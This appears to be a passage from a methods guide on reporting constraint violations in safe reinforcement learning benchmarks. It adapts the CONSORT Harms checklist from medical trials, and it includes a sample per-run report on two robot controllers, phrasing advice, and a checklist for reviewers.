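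Repeated comparisons can also let safety decline gradually. If each new version only has to be within 0.2 points of the previous one, the violation rate could rise by one point over five versions without any of them failing a test. Comparing every version with the same original system prevents this.

Applying the same test to task success instead of violations helps check that a system hasn't become safer by doing less. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues used this reasoning for cost. Their adaptation instructions made single responses 22% to 47% cheaper, but they declined to call this an efficiency gain because they had not shown that the answers were still about as correct.

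## Writing the violations section of a report

Even when a team counts and compares violations correctly, its report can leave readers unable to tell two methods apart. Medical researchers have had a detailed checklist for reporting harms since 2004. Many trial reports have not followed it, but it adapts well to benchmarks.

### CONSORT Harms 2022

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain, and more than 500 medical journals endorse it. Its 2010 version had one item on harms, which covered only "important" harms and left authors to decide which those were. A separate 2004 extension gave detailed instructions, but few journals endorsed it.

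Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) replaced that extension with *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* after examining 13 reviews of how well trials had followed it. Across the 522 trials reviewed, the share that met a given item ranged from 9% to 69%. Reporting was only slightly better after 2004 than before. Some items also demanded too much at once, including one with seven parts that ranged from the absolute risk in each group to the right measure for recurring events.

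The new version puts harms into the main checklist, so authors don't need a second one. Thirteen existing items now cover harms as well as benefits. They deal with the abstract, objectives, outcome definitions, blinding, statistical methods, participant numbers, follow-up dates, denominators, results with their precision, absolute and relative effects, additional analyses, limitations, and access to the protocol and data. Under three new items, authors should explain how they found harms that they had not specified in advance, give a reason for any outcome they leave out and say where to find it, and report zero events when there were none.

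The most useful items for a benchmark concern definitions, denominators and zeros. Junqueira and colleagues want each outcome described in enough detail for another team to use it, including the instrument, the time points and who made the assessment. They also want the number of participants behind every analysis, because labels such as "safety population" mean different things in different trials. The EQUATOR Network lists the basic counts for each group: participants at risk, deaths, withdrawals due to harms, participants with at least one harm and, where appropriate, total events.

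A diabetes trial that Junqueira and colleagues use as an example shows why reports should include zero counts. Its table lists thyroid cancer in 0 of 4,717 patients on the drug and 0 of 4,715 on placebo. Readers learn that the investigators looked for thyroid cancer, and can calculate an upper bound of about 0.06% for each group. The same table shows why reports should give both absolute and relative effects. Severe low blood sugar affected 31 patients on the drug and 55 on placebo, a relative reduction of 44% but an absolute difference of only half a percentage point.

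Junqueira and colleagues strongly advise against reporting only harms that reach a set frequency, such as 5% of participants. In a benchmark, that 5% threshold would remove every severe violation by methods A and B, even those from A's worst run, which had a rate of 3.9%.

They also warn about run-in periods, in which investigators give patients the drug before the trial and exclude those who react badly. A benchmark team does the same if it drops the training runs with the highest early costs.

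In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) have since added several of these requirements to the main checklist, which now calls for reporting all harms instead of only important ones. They recommend that authors keep using the 2022 harms extension until the two are fully aligned.

### Trials still leave harms out

Publishing a guideline does not ensure that anyone follows it. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) examined 184 drug trial reports published in four leading medical journals in 2015 and 2016. None mentioned the 2004 harms extension. Of the reports, 38% gave no method for collecting adverse events, and 89% included only some of the events collected. In 24%, readers could not tell whether there had been no serious adverse events or the authors had left them out. Only six reports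 (3%) stated that no serious adverse events had occurred.

More recent trials have similar gaps. *Inadequate Reporting of Harm From Randomized Clinical Trials in Top Medical Publications* (Zheng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examined 175 placebo-controlled drug trials from 2022 and 2023. The reports of 71% of them did not describe how researchers collected data on harmful symptoms, and again none cited the 2004 extension. Most of these trials came out too early to have used the 2022 version, so they are evidence about the 2004 one.

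Such reviews can show only that something is missing from an article. Comparing articles with the public register shows whether the investigators had the data. Strikić and Pranić (2026), in *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications*, compared the two for 68 trials of COVID-19 treatments. All 68 register entries reported the number of deaths, but 14 of the articles did not. Zero deaths were reported for 21 trials in the register but only 12 in the articles, so at least nine teams knew that nobody had died and didn't say so in print. Strikić and Pranić also found that 72% of the articles differed from the register in their lists of serious events, but this is weaker evidence of under-reporting than the missing death counts because it includes events that one source grouped and the other listed separately.

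Legal requirements seem to work better than advice, but only where they apply. A US rule that took effect in January 2017 required investigators to enter deaths from any cause in the register. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* (Vuković and Pranić, 2025) examined 258 trials and found that only the reporting of deaths improved over time. *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials*, a 2026 study of knee replacement trials, found that only one register entry omitted deaths after the rule took effect, but 25 of 32 journal articles still did.

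Journals may also influence how completely authors report. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which authors reported 25 of 27 CONSORT items more completely in journals that endorsed the checklist. They add that this doesn't prove endorsement was the cause. A conference that wants per-run violation counts would probably do better to require them in the submission form than to recommend them in its instructions.

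### From trial items to benchmark entries

The table translates the most relevant items. Apart from the counts for method A, the entries are invented.

| CONSORT Harms item | Benchmark counterpart | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in the abstract (1b) | Severe violations by each method | "40 of 10,000 episodes, 39 of them in one run" |
| Definition and assessment (6a) | Constraint, threshold and check | "Contact with a person at 0.1 m/s or more, from the contact log at every step" |
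| Harms not specified in advance (6c) | Violations found by chance | "We saw a robot block a fire exit in a video, wrote a check for this and ran it on every episode" |
| Blinding (11a) | Whether graders knew the method | "Two people graded shuffled logs without method names" |
| Participant numbers (13a) | Runs started, failed and analysed | "12 started, 2 diverged, 10 tested" |
| Denominators (16) | Episodes in which the violation was possible | "2 of the 200 rollouts with an unapproved payment" |
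| Omitted outcomes (17a2) | Constraints missing from the main text | "Appendix C covers the six motion constraints" |
| Zero events (17c) | Zero counts | "Pinning a person: 0 of 10,000 episodes" |
| Access to data (24) | Plan, code, weights and logs | "The repository has one line per episode" |

A benchmark report should also state whether its violation counts cover training, the final evaluation or both, because an agent may commit most of its violations while it is still learning. This information corresponds to the follow-up dates in item 14a.

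The comparison with trials is weakest on clustering, because each participant in an ordinary trial is a separate unit, whereas a benchmark has episodes within training runs. Cluster trials, in which investigators assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment, are a closer match, and CONSORT has a separate extension for them. Unlike most trial investigators, a benchmark team can print the result of every run without making the table too long or revealing anything about a patient.

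### A sample report on methods A and B

This sample uses the violation counts from the first section and the severity grades for the warehouse robot. The other details are invented.

> We trained warehouse robot controllers with methods A and B, using the same ten training seeds for both. We started ten runs of each method and analysed all of them. None diverged, and we restarted only one run, from method A, using the same seed after a power cut. We tested the final controller from each run in 1,000 episodes, all with at least one person in the warehouse. A severe violation is contact with a person at 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second (grade 3) or faster (grade 4). Code checked for contact at every step. We published the definitions, seeds and analysis plan before training. The first table shows the number of episodes with a severe violation in each run, and how many of those reached grade 4.

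| Run | A, severe | A, grade 4 | B, severe | B, grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 39 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 6 | 40 | 2 |

> The second table gives the rates with two-sided 95% intervals. The interval over runs comes from resampling the ten runs. It is unreliable for A because one run had 39 of the 40 violations.

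| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a severe violation | 40 of 10,000 (0.40%) | 40 of 10,000 (0.40%) |
| Interval, all episodes pooled | 0.29% to 0.54% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Interval, over training runs | 0% to 1.18% | 0.29% to 0.51% |
| Runs with any severe violation | 2 of 10 (2.5% to 55.6%) | 10 of 10 (69.2% to 100%) |
| Runs with a rate above 1% | 1 of 10 (0.3% to 44.5%) | 0 of 10 (0% to 30.8%) |
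| Rate in the worst run | 3.9% (2.8% to 5.3%) | 0.7% (0.3% to 1.4%) |

> The worst controller came from A's run 7. In 37 of its 39 episodes with a severe violation, the person was kneeling or bending. In the fastest collision, the robot turned into an aisle with a pallet and hit a kneeling worker at 1.3 metres per second. It braked only after contact. Training seed 20771 and evaluation seed 58364 reproduce the episode with the published code and weights. When we replayed it with the worker standing, the robot stopped in time. A's controllers completed 94% of deliveries and B's completed 93%. Neither method's controllers pinned a person against an object in any of their 10,000 episodes.

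The pooled interval describes the ten existing controllers, not the method. A report that gave only this interval would show A and B as identical.

If all of B's controllers had a true violation rate of 0.4%, the highest of ten counts would average about seven, which is what B's worst run had. There is therefore no reason to think that run's controller is worse than B's others. Chance cannot plausibly explain the count of 39 in A's worst run, so it makes sense to look for a cause there.

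A buyer learns more from the five-sentence account of the collision than from the rate. The account suggests that the controller fails to recognise people who are not upright, which the buyer can test for directly. For a language-model agent, a seed may not reproduce the episode, so the team should publish the full log with the versions of the model and harness. If the log contains a working attack on a live system, the team can share it privately with reviewers instead.

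### The sentence in the abstract

Many readers see only the abstract, sometimes because the article is behind a paywall. Junqueira and colleagues therefore want harms in the abstract, and their example gives the number of women with serious events and the total in each group. For methods A and B, the data support this sentence:

"Methods A and B each had severe violations in 40 of 10,000 test episodes. For A, 39 of those episodes came from one of its ten training runs, while every run of B had between one and seven."

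The sentence "Both methods violate in 0.4% of episodes" would also be true of the same data, but a reader would reasonably conclude from it that the choice between them doesn't matter for safety. A writer could also favour either method without saying anything false, by mentioning only A's eight clean runs or only its worst one.

### Phrases to replace

| Avoid | Write instead |
|---|---|
| "No violations" | "No severe violations in 1,000 episodes with one controller (95% upper bound 0.30%)" |
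| "The policy is safe" | "The policy's mean cost was 19, within the budget of 25" |
| "0.0%" | "4 of 10,000 rollouts (0.04%)" |
| "No significant difference in safety" | "5 of 1,000 episodes against 0 of 1,000, a difference of 0.5 points (95% interval 0.02 to 1.2)" |
| "Halves the violation rate" | "Reduces severe violations from 4 to 2 per 1,000 episodes" |
| "We excluded failed seeds" | "Two of 12 runs diverged, and we count both as faulty" |
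| "Violations were rare and minor" | The count at each severity grade |

Junqueira and colleagues advise against using the words "safe" and "safety" at all. "Safe" can suggest that a treatment causes no harm, or that somebody has judged its benefits to be greater than its harms. They had to add corrections even to several of their own examples of good reporting, because the trial authors had used the words. Researchers who work on "safe reinforcement learning" or "safety benchmarks" can't avoid the words entirely, but they can reserve them for the names of the field and the benchmark, and describe results by naming the constraint and giving the number of violations.

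### Space, compute and incentives

Such tables can go in an appendix or a data file when they are too long for the main text. A benchmark with eight tasks, seven methods and ten runs, for example, would need 560 rows. The main text then needs three numbers for each method and task: the total count, the number of runs with any severe violation, and the count in the worst run. For trials, Phillips and colleagues similarly encourage authors to put details in supplements, but warn against moving all the data on adverse events there without a summary in the article.

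Limited compute is a good reason to train few systems, but it doesn't justify leaving out each system's results. Anyone who publishes a mean over ten runs has already calculated the ten individual numbers, so reporting them requires no extra computation. Even a file with one line for each of the 20,000 episodes in the sample would probably be about a megabyte.

Incentives are a more serious obstacle. A team that reports a run with 39 severe violations may look worse than a rival that publishes only a mean, even if the rival's runs varied just as much. Authors have little reason to include a table of per-run counts while reviewers treat its absence as normal. If a conference asked every team for these counts, honest teams would no longer be at this disadvantage.

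### The order of a reviewer's checks

A reviewer can save time by first checking for problems that would make the rest of the analysis irrelevant. For example, a correctly calculated interval means little if the team chose which runs to include after seeing their results.

1. Decide whether the paper makes a claim about a finished system or a training method. A claim about a method needs several training runs.
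2. Find out how many runs the team started and what happened to each. If the paper gives only the number analysed, ask about the others.
3. Read the definition of a violation and compare it with the registered plan, if there is one. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, in which 62% had changed, added or dropped a primary outcome. None of the reports mentioned it.
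4. Turn every percentage back into a count. A rate of 0.4% may be one violation in 250 rollouts or 40 in 10,000. If no whole number fits, some runs or episodes may be missing.
5. Look at how the violations are spread across runs, and find the worst one.
6. Check whether the intervals and tests treat runs or episodes as independent, and whether a count of zero has an upper bound.
7. Look for constraints that the methods section mentions but the results do not.
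8. Read the abstract again and compare it with the tables.

If a report leaves out the per-run data, the reviewer should ask for one line per run, giving the training seed, whether the run finished, the number of evaluation episodes, and the number of episodes with a violation at each severity grade. For methods A and B, that would be 20 lines. If the authors have lost the logs but kept the weights, they can test the controllers again.

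A mean and standard deviation can sometimes reveal a bad run before the authors reply. Violation counts can't be negative, so if k runs have a mean count of μ, their sample standard deviation can be at most

μ × √k,

which happens when one run has all the violations. For ten runs with a mean of 4, the limit is 12.6. A's standard deviation is 12.3, so nearly all of its violations must have come from one run. B's is 1.8. The same limit applies to costs.

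If the authors can't supply the counts or retest the controllers, the reviewer can ask them to state in the abstract that the violation rate is an average over N runs and that they don't know how much it varied from run to run.
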